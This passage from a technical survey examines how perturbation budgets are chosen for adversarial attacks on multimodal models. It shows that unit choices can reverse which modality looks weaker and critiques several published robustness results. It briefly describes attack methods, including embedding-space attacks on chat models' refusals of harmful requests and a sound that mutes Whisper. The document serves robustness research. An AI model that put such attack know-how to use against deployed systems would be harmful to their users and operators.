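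On these figures audio is the weaker modality. Suppose an engineer stores the audio as 16-bit integers, from −32,768 to 32,767, instead of fractions between −1 and 1. The model first divides each integer by 32,768, so its answer for each clip is unchanged. But its gradient norm for audio falls to 5/32,768, and the audio distance to failure rises to about 6,554. Vision is still at 0.5, so it is now weaker by a factor of about 13,000. The joint radius rises to almost exactly 0.5, and the best joint attack changes almost only the images.

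Storing the images as integers too does not restore the original order, because on a scale from 0 to 255 the vision distance is 127.5, still far below 6,554.

An obvious remedy is to divide each distance by the l2 norm of the input. Suppose that, on the original scales, the images have a norm of 100 and the audio has a norm of 20. A rather dark colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a norm of about 100, and ten seconds of quiet speech at 16,000 samples per second might have a norm of 20. The distance to failure is then 0.5% of the input's norm for vision and 1% for audio, so vision is again the weaker modality.

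| How the distance is measured | Vision | Audio | Weaker modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scales | 0.5 | 0.2 | Audio |
| Audio as 16-bit integers | 0.5 | 6,554 | Vision |
| Images as 8-bit integers, audio as 16-bit integers | 127.5 | 6,554 | Vision |
| Share of the input's norm | 0.5% | 1% | Vision |

Each row of the table implies an exchange rate, which is the number of units of vision change that one unit of audio change counts as. On the original scales, audio is weaker if the rate is below 2.5, and vision is weaker if it is above 2.5. Comparing the raw numbers sets the rate at 1. Dividing by the input norms sets it at 100/20 = 5, and storing the audio as integers sets it at 32,768. Dividing by the norms gives the same answer in any units, but 5 may still be the wrong rate for a particular attacker or listener.

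### Inputs of different lengths

Putting every modality on a similar scale and giving each the same l-infinity limit, ε, does not solve the problem. The largest allowed change has an l2 size of ε√d, which grows with the number of values, d, as it does with denser point clouds.

With ε at 0.01, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can change by up to 3.88 in l2 norm, while one second of audio at 16,000 samples per second can change by only 1.26. Recording the same second at 48,000 samples per second raises that limit to 2.19, though the sound is much the same.

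Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest converting an l-infinity limit into an l2 limit by multiplying it by √d, which they show keeps the average signal-to-noise ratio constant across input sizes. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) instead chooses the l2 limit so that the set of allowed changes has approximately the same volume as under the l-infinity limit, which gives ε₂ = √(d/π) × ε∞. For an MNIST digit with d = 784 pixels and an l-infinity limit of 0.1, multiplying by √d gives 2.8, while matching the volumes gives 1.58.

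Even the value of d can be unclear. For CIFAR-10, the volume rule turned a limit of 2/255 into 36/255, which matches the formula if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. But each pixel has three colour values, and if d is 3,072, the result is about 63/255.

The number of inputs may also affect how vulnerable the model is. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the effect of many small changes grows in proportion to this number. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, so the effect grows with its square root. They proved this for many common architectures at the start of training, and found that the pattern persisted afterwards unless they regularised the network strongly. If it carries over to the parts of a fusion model, input count alone would make an image branch with 150,528 inputs about three times as vulnerable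 at the start of training as an audio branch with 16,000.

The choice of norm also matters for real data. Risse and colleagues scaled all values to between 0 and 1 and measured the shortest distance between two examples from different classes. In the l-infinity norm, it was 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.26 for a data set of smartphone motion readings. In the l2 norm, it was 3.61 for CIFAR-10 but only 1.26 for the motion readings. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 is a little over a third of that distance in both data sets, while an l2 budget of 1 is 28% of it for CIFAR-10 and 79% for the motion readings.

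### Which rankings survive a change of units

The reversal in the worked example does not depend on the particular numbers. Multiplying every value in one modality by s multiplies its distance to failure by s and leaves the other distances unchanged. If the distances are r₁, r₂ and r₃, multipliers of 1/r₁, 2/r₂ and 3/r₃ turn them into 1, 2 and 3, and other multipliers can produce any other order. The same is true of distances averaged over a test set. The exceptions are modalities with a distance of zero, because the model is already wrong, and modalities in which no change can cause an error.

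If a change of units multiplies perturbation sizes by s, robust accuracy at a budget of ε equals the earlier accuracy at ε/s. On a graph of accuracy against budget, this stretches or squeezes the curve horizontally but not vertically. The accuracy that remains under unlimited changes to one modality is therefore the same in any units.

Comparisons between defences can also remain valid after a change of units. Two defences for the same model receive the same inputs, so rescaling only relabels the pairs of limits εᵥ and εₐ, and does so identically for both. If one defence has higher robust accuracy than the other at every pair, it still does after the change.

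Suppose defence A produces the linear model above, with a margin of 1 and gradient norms of 2 for vision and 5 for audio. Under separate budgets, it fails once 2εᵥ + 5εₐ reaches 1. Defence B has the same margin and gradient norms of 4 and 3, so it fails once 4εᵥ + 3εₐ reaches 1. With limits of 0.05 for vision and 0.2 for audio, only A fails, but raising the vision limit to 0.25 and lowering the audio limit to 0.05 makes B fail instead.

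A researcher who tests only equal limits will find a tie, because both defences fail at 1/7. Repeating the test with the audio stored as integers makes A look twice as robust, since A now fails at about 0.5 and B at about 0.25. Neither model has changed, but the test now allows far smaller changes to the sound, where A was weak.

Defence C, with gradient norms of 1 and 4, withstands everything that A withstands and more, so C is better than A at any exchange rate. Choosing between A and B requires an exchange rate because each is better for some pairs of limits.

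Published results for a single modality include some rankings of defences that change with the budget and others that stay the same. Risse and colleagues compared defences on CIFAR-10 by their error rates under attack. At a budget of 1/255, adversarial training had an error rate of 38%, compared with 43% for a method that trains on a robust form of the loss. At 4/255 the order reversed, with error rates of 68% for adversarial training and 57% for the robust-loss method. A third method, designed to protect against several norms at once, had higher error rates than the robust-loss method at all three budgets tested. Changing the pixel scale would not alter any of these rankings, but the choice between adversarial training and the robust-loss method depends on which budget matters.

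### A lower bound for two modalities

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derive a joint radius for a common kind of fusion model. They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied single-source attacks in 2022. In their model, each modality has its own encoder, which turns the input into features, and a linear classifier combines the features. For the correct class and its closest rival, each modality m has three quantities:

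- ζₘ is the margin, or how clearly the modality's features favour the correct class.
- cₘ is the integration factor, or how much weight the classifier gives to that margin.
- τₘ is the Lipschitz constant, or the most that the margin can change for each unit of l2 change to the input.

With b for a constant difference between the two classes, the smallest joint change that makes them tie has an l2 size of at least

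(cᵥζᵥ + cₐζₐ + b) / √((cᵥτᵥ)² + (cₐτₐ)²)

The numerator is the model's lead for the correct class over its rival, and the denominator combines that lead's sensitivity to each input. With a lead of 1 and products cτ of 2 and 5, the bound is 1/√(2² + 5²) = 1/√29, the same as in the linear example. When the attacker changes only one modality, the denominator is just that modality's product, cₘτₘ.

Yang and colleagues call this product the vulnerability indicator, η, and use it to explain why fusion models often have one especially vulnerable modality. During training, a model learns to rely on the modality that is easiest to learn from and gives it a large c. If that modality also has a large τ, a small change to it has a large effect on the answer.

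The explanation is plausible, but both the bound and the indicator depend on units. Storing the audio as 16-bit integers leaves the lead unchanged and divides τₐ by 32,768, so ηₐ shrinks by the same factor. The choice of units can therefore give the ratio ηᵥ/ηₐ any positive value, so a ratio of 1 does not mean that the modalities are equally vulnerable.

The ratio is still useful for comparing two models that receive the same inputs. If a training method doubles ηᵥ/ηₐ in one set of units, the ratio also doubles in any other. Yang and colleagues use the ratio partly in this way, to show that their training method reduces the imbalance between modalities.

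They tested the idea on Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of ten-second clips of 31 human actions that people can both see and hear, such as playing an instrument. A normally trained model had an accuracy of 0.643. A PGD attack with an l2 size of 1 reduced accuracy to 0.616 when it changed the visual input and to 0.110 when it changed the audio.

The gap is very large, but the comparison is meaningful only if an l2 change of 1 means the same in both inputs. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, such a change alters each colour value by only 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. An image attack with a larger budget might well have done as much damage as the audio attack.

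### Removing a modality

Yang and colleagues also tested the model with one modality missing. Accuracy was 0.480 without vision and 0.230 without audio. This test needs no unit for measuring change, so researchers do not have to decide how many units of sound equal one unit of light. They still have to choose what replaces the missing input, such as silence, a blank frame or an average value.

This supports the view that the model relies more on audio than on vision, but it does not establish that audio is easier to attack. Removing an input tests how much it contributes to the answer (cζ in the bound), while an attack tests how sensitive the answer is to changes in that input (cτ). A model could get most of its lead from vision and still be very sensitive to small changes in audio.

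The results also confirm that the ranking under attack can reverse. If removing vision means showing the model blank frames, then an attacker with a large enough vision budget could blank the frames too and bring accuracy down to 0.480 or lower. A small enough audio budget would leave accuracy near 0.643. So vision must be the weaker modality at some exchange rate.

Attacking an input can do more harm than removing it. The audio attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0.110, about half its accuracy with no audio. The vision attack did less harm than removing the frames, which again suggests that it was weak.

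The test is especially useful for text, where l2 attacks do not directly apply. On Food101, where a model identifies dishes from a picture and some text, Yang and colleagues attacked only the images. Accuracy fell from 0.822 to 0.728 under the attack, to 0.783 without the images, and to 0.050 without the text. The model clearly depended on the text, but the test does not measure how many words an attacker would need to change.

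*Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* describes another test that needs no units. The test gives models an image and a text that point to different answers, then records which source each model's answer matches. Most of the models clearly preferred one source, often the text, even when the image was important.

After Yang and colleagues applied their own training method on Kinetics-Sounds, the model's accuracy was 0.758 with both inputs, 0.560 without vision and 0.591 without audio, so it now relied slightly more on vision. But attacks on audio still did far more damage, reducing accuracy to 0.327, compared with 0.682 for attacks on vision. We can't tell from these accuracies whether the audio branch is more sensitive or an l2 change of 1 is simply a larger change to the audio than to the images.

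## Using one number, or customary numbers, for every modality

The simplest way to set budgets for several modalities is to scale every input to a similar range and use the same ε for all of them. This implicitly treats a change of one unit in one modality as equivalent to a change of one unit in any other, whatever the units are. The value of ε usually comes from research on images, where 8/255 is common.

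### What 8/255 allows

The same limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, permits very different changes.

| Input | Scale | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 0 to 1 | 8 of 255 levels, 3.1% of the range |
| Audio sample | −1 to 1 | 1,028 steps of 16-bit audio, 1.6% of the range |
| Coordinate of a point | 1 unit is 1 metre | 3.1 centimetres |
| Coordinate of a point | 1 unit is 70 metres | 2.2 metres |
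| Word | None | None |

The audio limit is about one and a half times the peak amplitude of the sound that stopped Whisper from transcribing speech. For point clouds, the distance the limit allows depends on the scale. It can be 3.1 centimetres, which is below the smallest budget in the LiDAR-SHIELD detection tests, or 2.2 metres, which could put a pedestrian in another lane. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so a point that moves diagonally can travel √3 times as far, or 5.4 centimetres on one scale and 3.8 metres on the other.

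Words have no such scale, because the numbers that software gives to tokens are arbitrary, and no two tokens are 0.031 apart. A researcher can add the change to a word's embedding instead, but the result will rarely match the embedding of a real word, so an attacker usually could not type it.

### One budget for six modalities

*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests a single budget across several kinds of input. This is a different team from the Liao and colleagues who attacked speech features. They tested three encoders, ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind, which turn different kinds of input into embeddings in one shared space. The embedding of a barking sound, for example, should be close to that of a dog photograph. To classify an input, the software picks the class whose fixed embedding is most similar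 to the input's.

UniBind accepts all six modalities in the study: images, video, point clouds, audio, thermal images and recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness at each pixel. Liao and colleagues tested LanguageBind on four of these and ImageBind on three. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with l-infinity limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. For thermal images they ran only two of the four attacks, because that task has two classes. UniBind's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

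| Test set | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Share of accuracy lost at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, images | 82.9 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 95 |
| Places365, images | 38.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 98 |
| MSR-VTT, video | 34.7 | 17.0 | 15.5 | 13.7 | 51 |
| UCF-101, video | 74.3 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 12.5 | 73 |
| N-ImageNet, event camera | 12.7 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 51 |
| ModelNet40, point clouds | 71.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
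| LLVIP, thermal images | 72.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 88 |
| ESC-50, audio | 70.6 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 89 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual inputs such as audio and point clouds are especially vulnerable, but their results support this for point clouds and not for audio. At 2/255, one encoder lost 89% of its accuracy on audio and 95% on ImageNet photographs. ImageNet also had the largest drop in percentage points of any test set, 78.9. The other two encoders also lost more of their accuracy on ImageNet than on audio, 96% against 88% for ImageBind and 91% against 88% for LanguageBind.

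Video was UniBind's most robust modality but LanguageBind's least robust. LanguageBind's accuracy on UCF-101 fell from 71.5% to 0.4% at a budget of 2/255. Both models were tested on the same data with the same budget, so the difference must come from the encoders or from how well the attack worked on each. UniBind's video scores barely fell between 2/255 and 8/255, which can happen when an attack fails to find the remaining errors.

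The tasks also differ. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so many wrong answers may lie close to the right one, while the thermal task has only one wrong answer. Even the smallest budget, 2/255, was too large to separate the modalities well. At that budget, UniBind had already lost more than half its accuracy on all eight test sets, so the results do not show which set needed the smallest perturbation to lose half.

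Liao and colleagues do not say how they scaled each input, so the physical size of the attacks is unclear. If the audio limit of 2/255 applied to a waveform running from −1 to 1, each sample could change by up to 257 steps of 16-bit audio. But ImageBind takes sound as a mel spectrogram. If the limit applied to a spectrogram whose 0 to 1 scale covered 80 decibels, each cell could change by up to about 0.6 decibels.

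The point clouds raise the same problem. ModelNet40 contains computer models of objects such as chairs and aeroplanes, and researchers often scale each one to fit a sphere of radius 1. On that scale, 2/255 moves a coordinate by 0.4% of the sphere's diameter, and a fall in accuracy from 71.8% to zero would reveal a striking weakness. On a much smaller scale, the same limit could scramble an object's shape, so the fall would be unsurprising.

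### Scores that rise with the budget

Liao and colleagues then tried to protect UniBind by adding a small network, called a head, after each modality's encoder. They left the encoders unchanged and trained the heads on inputs attacked beforehand with a budget of 8/255. The heads trained with an ordinary classification loss produced these accuracies, in per cent.

| Input | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
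|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, images | 63.8 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| ModelNet40, point clouds | 31.0 | 53.4 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| LLVIP, thermal images | 74.5 | 93.0 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| ESC-50, audio | 40.1 | 35.4 | 45.6 | 48.3 |

Point clouds seem to have gone from the weakest modality to one of the strongest. But, as with the points added to lidar scans, a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. The attacker may also leave the input alone. If R(ε) is the true robust accuracy at budget ε, then

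R(8/255) ≤ R(4/255) ≤ R(2/255) ≤ R(0),

where R(0) is the accuracy without an attack. The point-cloud head got 31.0% of unaltered inputs right and 61.5% of attacked ones, so an attacker would have caused more errors by doing nothing.

The likely cause is how the test examples were made. Liao and colleagues do not say whether they attacked the finished model, including its head, or reused examples made against the encoder alone. The scores suggest reuse, because AutoAttack normally counts an input as an error if the model already gets it wrong, so running it on the finished model should never give a score above the accuracy without an attack. Examples made against the encoder alone may shift embeddings in a regular way that a head can learn to recognise, and a larger shift is easier to recognise.

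The thermal results fit this explanation closely. At 8/255, the unprotected UniBind was right only 0.2% of the time. Because there are only two classes, "person" and "background", reversing all its answers would make it right 99.8% of the time. At 2/255 and 4/255, reversing the answers would give 91.1% and 98.4%, close to the head's scores of 93.0% and 97.6%. A head that has learned to do little more than reverse answers offers no protection against an attacker who takes it into account.

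A safer way to read such a table is to take, for each modality, the lowest score at the chosen budget or any smaller one, including zero. At 8/255, this means true robust accuracy is at most 31.0% for point clouds, 35.4% for audio, 74.5% for thermal images and 4.7% for photographs. Attacks aimed at the finished model could lower all four figures. This method works in any units because it compares each modality only with itself.

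### Equal budgets for sound and vision

The research on single-source attacks used equal budgets for camera and lidar inputs from KITTI, and studies of models that combine sound and vision have often done the same. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, studied a model that recognises events, such as someone playing the cello, from six seconds of sound and one video frame. They attacked the raw waveform and the frame, each with an l-infinity limit of 0.06. On the usual scales, that is about 15 of 255 pixel levels and 1,966 steps of 16-bit audio.

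The modality that looked weaker depended on how the model combined its features. One version concatenated the audio and visual features, and another added them. Both had an accuracy of 88.5% on music clips without an attack, and fell to 45.2% when Tian and Xu attacked the frame with a single gradient step. The same attack on the sound reduced accuracy to 51.9% in the version that concatenated features, so vision looked weaker there, and to 35.6% in the version that added them, where audio looked weaker.

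The test set had only 104 clips, so these gaps amount to seven and ten clips, but three other ways of combining features gave a similar pattern. Audio was weaker in the two that mixed the features by addition, and vision was slightly weaker in the one that kept them separate. The inputs and budgets stayed the same throughout, so a difference in units cannot explain the reversal.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, set the same l2 limit of 0.1 for attacks on video and on a table of mel features computed from the sound. On AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips labeled with 527 kinds of sound, the model's mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1, was 0.427 without an attack. Attacking the video lowered it to 0.339, and attacking the audio lowered it slightly more, to 0.310.

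On Kinetics-Sounds, the order reversed and the gap became very large. Li and colleagues suggest that the task decides which modality matters, with sound dominating in AudioSet and video in Kinetics-Sounds. However, Yang and colleagues also gave sound and vision equal l2 budgets on Kinetics-Sounds and found that audio was far weaker. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three models on versions of this data set.

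| Study | Limit for each modality | No attack | Audio attacked | Vision attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Xu | l-infinity, 0.06 | 72.4 | 36.4 | 26.4 |
| Li and colleagues | l2, 0.1 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 6.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | l2, 1 | 64.3 | 11.0 | 61.6 |

The task therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The models and the versions of the data set also differ, and the budgets are only numerically equal. Pixels and mel features have unrelated scales, so an l2 change of 0.1 to one is not necessarily equivalent to an l2 change of 0.1 to the other.

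### Customary budgets for each modality

Some researchers instead give each modality a limit that seems normal for it. In *Push-Pull*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked TalkNet, a model that uses audio and face video to decide whether a person is speaking. They judged that the largest unnoticeable change was numerically far smaller for audio than for video, so they always set the l-infinity limit for video to 1,000 times the limit for audio.

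Chen and colleagues attacked a model on 450 clips that it had already classified correctly, so its mean average precision started at 100%. In the strongest test reported for separate modalities, with limits of 0.5 for video and 0.0005 for audio, mean average precision fell to 77% when they attacked the video and to 99% when they attacked the audio. Attacking both reduced it to 65.2%. They conclude that attacks on video are more effective, possibly because a clip contains far more pixels than audio samples.

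The ratio of 1,000 to 1 is misleading, however, because most of the gap comes from the units. Chen and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, but a limit of 0.5 makes sense only if pixels run from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would let an attacker turn mid-grey into black or white. People would surely notice that, yet five volunteers who compared altered clips with the originals did little better than guess. On a scale from 0 to 255, the limit is half a level, or about 0.002 when the pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That is only about four times the audio limit, if the audio samples run from −1 to 1.

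Some studies define separate limits without giving their values. For example, *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack with an average success rate of 95.2% across eight models. Without the limits, readers cannot tell how much change that success required. The paper also includes a more transparent test, which blanked out up to 30% of the duration of the sound or the video. Removing video did more harm than removing the same share of the sound. This test uses a unit that both modalities share, time, but like removing a whole modality, it measures how much a model relies on an input, not how easy that input is to attack.

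Text needs a different kind of limit from images and audio. In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used l-infinity limits of 8/255 for images and 0.01 for audio, but for text they capped changes at 10% of the tokens. Their attacks try to make an input match a concept the attacker chooses. For example, a dishonest seller might alter a product photograph so that it appears in searches for handbags.

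The attacker in this study does not know the exact words that people will search for. The older Illusion Attack aims at one specific description, while the new method aims at many likely ones at once. The table shows each method's success rate, in per cent, when the attacker changed text or audio. In the retrieval tests, an attack succeeded if the altered input came first in the search results.

| Task and method | Text | Audio |
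|---|---|---|
| Classification, older method | 26.0 | 100.0 |
| Classification, new method | 37.3 | 100.0 |
| Retrieval, older method | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Retrieval, new method | 24.3 | 65.3 |

For comparison, the new method's success rate on images averaged 98.3% for classification and 77.7% for retrieval. Zhang and colleagues conclude that text is the hardest modality to attack and that audio is about as easy as images. They say text is harder because an attacker must replace whole tokens and cannot make fine adjustments.

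That is a plausible reason, but the ranking could also come from the size of the limits. A 10% cap allows one replacement in a ten-token caption, while an image attacker can adjust every pixel. The text and audio tests also used different data sets. For retrieval, the older method gives the reverse order, with text easier to attack than audio.

Customary limits vary even within one modality. The same study uses 8/255 for images when the attacker can see the model's gradients, but 16/255 when the attacker can only send queries. The audio limits vary much more, from 0.0005 in Chen and colleagues to 0.06 in Tian and Xu, a factor of 120 if all the limits apply to samples between −1 and 1.

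Each pair of limits also implies an exchange rate between sound and vision. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, one unit of change to the sound counts as one unit of change to the picture in Tian and Xu, about three in Zhang and colleagues, and about four in Chen and colleagues. In the linear example, where the distance to failure is 0.5 for vision and 0.2 for audio, the two modalities are equally robust at a rate of 2.5. Audio is therefore the weaker modality at Tian and Xu's rate, and vision is weaker at the other two.

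## Budgets set in proportion to the input's size

A limit of 0.01 on each audio sample allows noise that would be faint behind a shout but could drown out a whisper. A relative budget corrects for this by setting the limit as a fraction, λ, of the input's own norm:

ε = λ‖x‖

With λ at 0.01, an attacker can change an input by up to 1% of its norm, whatever units the input is measured in. The limit is 0.2 for an input with a norm of 20 and 1 for an input with a norm of 100.

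Audio engineers make the same comparison with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

An attacker who uses the whole budget makes a change of size λ‖x‖₂, so the ratio is −20 × log₁₀(λ). A higher ratio means a smaller change.

| λ | SNR (dB) | Energy of the change, as a share of the input's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 60 | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 40 | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 0.25% |
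| 0.1 | 20 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

### Converting an image budget and an audio budget

The l2 norm of N values is √N times their root-mean-square (RMS), the square root of their average squared value. A relative l2 budget limits the ratio of the change's norm to the input's norm, so √N cancels and leaves the ratio of their RMS values. The budget can therefore also be compared across inputs of different lengths.

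If an attacker changes every colour value in an image with an RMS value of 0.5 by the full 8/255, or 0.0314, the ratio of the image's RMS value to the change is 0.5/0.0314 = 15.9, or about 24 dB. For speech with an RMS value of 0.05, changing every sample by 0.01 gives a ratio of 5, or about 14 dB.

The image change is about three times as large as the audio change in absolute terms, but about a third as large relative to the input. Matching the image's 24 dB would require a limit of about 0.003 on each speech sample.

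For these two inputs, one unit of change to an audio sample is equivalent to ten units of change to a colour value under a relative budget, compared with about three under the customary limits.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) was an early use of the relative measure for images. It estimated the smallest l2 change that fools a network, divided it by the image's norm and averaged the result over a test set. To find that change, the method treats the network as linear near the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary and repeats until the network's prediction changes. The average was 0.0019 (54 dB) for GoogLeNet on large photographs and 0.2 (14 dB) for LeNet, a small network, on MNIST digits. With the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the GoogLeNet figure was 0.047, about 25 times as large, partly because that test used the same step size for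 every image, large enough to fool 90% of them.

### Speech tests at a fixed ratio

Recordings vary in loudness, so speech researchers often fix the signal-to-noise ratio and let ε vary. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate limit for each utterance, ε = ‖x‖₂ × 10^(−s/20), for target ratios s of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. They scaled background chatter and a competing speaker to the same targets, so they could compare an attack with ordinary noise of equal energy.

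At high signal-to-noise ratios, ordinary noise left the internal representations of two speech models close to those for clean speech, but adversarial noise still disturbed the early layers. Two changes of the same relative size can therefore affect a model very differently, so a relative budget limits the size of an attack without predicting its effect.

Their Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. They capped it at the target level but did not scale it up when it was quieter. For speech with an RMS value of 0.05, this noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 dB, so the tests labelled 0 and 10 dB would contain the same noise, which would be quieter than either label indicates.

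A relative budget can also set an l-infinity limit, but the formula must use the signal's RMS value instead of its l2 norm. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) gives the limit on each sample as ‖x‖₂ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. Ten seconds of quiet speech has a norm of about 20. At 20 dB, which is a ratio of 10, the formula read literally would let every sample change by 2, the full range of audio scaled from −1 to 1. Using the RMS value of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.005, so the researchers presumably meant a norm averaged over the samples.

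Absolute and relative budgets often agree for typical speech. In *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* (2023), an absolute limit of 40 produced signal-to-noise ratios of around 33 dB. If the limit is in steps of 16-bit audio and the attack changed every sample by the full amount, the speech had an RMS amplitude of about 0.055 of full scale.

Decibel figures in different papers may not measure the same thing. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognisers, uses the relative loudness of the added noise, and compares −31 dB to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. Researchers often calculate relative loudness from the largest samples in the noise and the speech. If speech with an RMS value of 0.05 peaks at 0.5, noise with a magnitude of 0.01 at every sample is 34 dB below it by that measure, but only 14 dB below it by energy.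 Neither figure shows whether a listener would notice the noise. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) makes this point about the signal-to-noise ratio.

### What counts as zero

Setting a budget as a fraction of the input's norm makes sense only if zero means that nothing is there. In audio, zero does mean silence, but the rule still gives odd results for quiet recordings. If a nearly silent recording has an RMS value of 0.0005, a budget 40 dB below the signal allows a typical change of 0.000005. This is about a sixth of one step in a 16-bit file, too small for the file to record on most samples. For a completely silent recording the budget is zero, even though someone could still add sound with a loudspeaker.

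The opposite problem arises when one budget covers a whole recording. Suppose someone speaks for nine seconds at an RMS value of 0.05 and pauses for one. At 20 dB, the attacker can make a change with an l2 norm of about 1.9 and put all of it into the pause. That produces noise with an RMS value of 0.015, almost a third of the level of the speech, where nothing masks it. Setting a separate limit for each short stretch of sound would prevent this, but would also rule out attacks like the one that mutes Whisper with a short sound before the speech begins.

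Zero is black in an image, so a brighter image gets a larger budget. If an image's pixel values have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, their RMS is √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36. Adding 0.3 to every value raises the RMS to 0.63 but leaves the contrast of every edge and texture unchanged, as long as no value exceeds the top of the scale. With λ at 0.05, the typical change allowed rises from 4.6 to 8.1 levels out of 255.

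Small input norms may account for part of the high MNIST score in *DeepFool*. The digits are white on black, so most pixels are zero. Redrawing them black on white would multiply a typical norm by about 2.8. If the network's first layer reversed the inversion, the smallest change that fools it would stay the same, but the score would fall from 0.2 to about 0.07.

Subtracting each picture's average value removes the effect of brightness. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of the data also does this, as in one of the weighted norms that Erdemir and colleagues tested. But if the budget depends on a picture's own variation, a plain wall gets almost none, just as silence does under the original rule.

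The problem is clearest in point clouds, because the origin of their coordinates is arbitrary. For example, the points on a car 30 metres from a lidar sensor might have an RMS distance of 1.5 metres from the car's centre. With λ at 0.01, the typical movement allowed depends on whether the coordinates are measured from the sensor or from the car's centre.

| Origin | RMS distance of the points from the origin | Typical movement allowed |
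|---|---|---|
| Centre of the car | 1.5 m | 1.5 cm |
| Sensor | 30 m | 30 cm |
| Corner of a city map, 5 km away | 5 km | 50 m |

The car, the sensor and the detector could be the same in all three cases. For comparison, movements of up to 10 centimetres nearly disabled PointPillars on KITTI. Thermal images that record temperature have a similar problem. One per cent of 30 °C is 0.3 degrees, but one per cent of the same temperature in kelvin, 303 K, is about 3 degrees.

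### Fractions of an embedding

Text has no loudness or brightness, so researchers usually set relative budgets for it on embeddings. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) limits the change to each word's embedding to a fraction of that embedding's norm. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) instead lets each token's embedding change by 5% to 10% of the average norm of all the token embeddings in the model, or 26 to 20 dB below that average. The percentage depends on the model.

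*Band Together*, the study of attacks that promote items to many users, limits the changes to each product's picture and text during training to 10% of the corresponding embedding's norm. It also coordinates the two changes so that they push in the same direction. On clothing from Amazon, an attack raised the share of users who saw an unpopular item in their top 50 recommendations from 0.036% to 1.419%. The same kind of attack raised the share to 0.306% after training without the coordination, and to 0.038% after coordinated training. In tests with limits from 2.5% to 10%, larger training limits generally gave more protection.

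A dishonest seller can change a photograph or a description but usually can't edit its embedding directly. The same 10% limit applies to both embeddings, but we can't tell from it which photographs or descriptions would produce the allowed changes.

For text, a perturbation budget on embeddings may be too small to turn any token into another. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the l-infinity distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small language model, to its nearest neighbour. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106, so the study's budget of 0.001 was a thirtieth of the smallest change that turns one token into another.

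Many researchers accept this because they want to improve training, not to imitate an attacker. In *FreeLB* (2019), the changed embeddings are "virtual" adversarial examples, made only for their effect on the model. The evidence is mixed on whether such training helps models resist real text attacks. *SemRoDe* (2024) reports relatively minor gains from training on changed embeddings, and notes that attacks that replace words do not obey an l2 limit.

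Xhonneux and colleagues found a much larger benefit. They trained chat models to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker changed the embeddings, then tested them against attacks written in ordinary tokens. The models became substantially harder to attack, and the training needed about 299 times less computation than a method that searched for token attacks. The robustness tests used only 40 requests, but a real user could send the kind of attack they used.

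A budget in feature space is incomplete unless it specifies the layer as well as the size of the change. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) measured how realistic errors in text shifted sentence embeddings, and used the results to help choose a limit of 0.0001 on the change to each number. In a separate comparison, accuracy was about 58% with perturbed embeddings and about 7% with a perturbed first encoder layer.

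### Moving the budget to the most vulnerable modality

*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* combines a relative budget with an attack that divides it unequally. The researchers chose feature space so they could apply the same constraint to every modality. They also developed a defence, VARMAT, from the same calculation.

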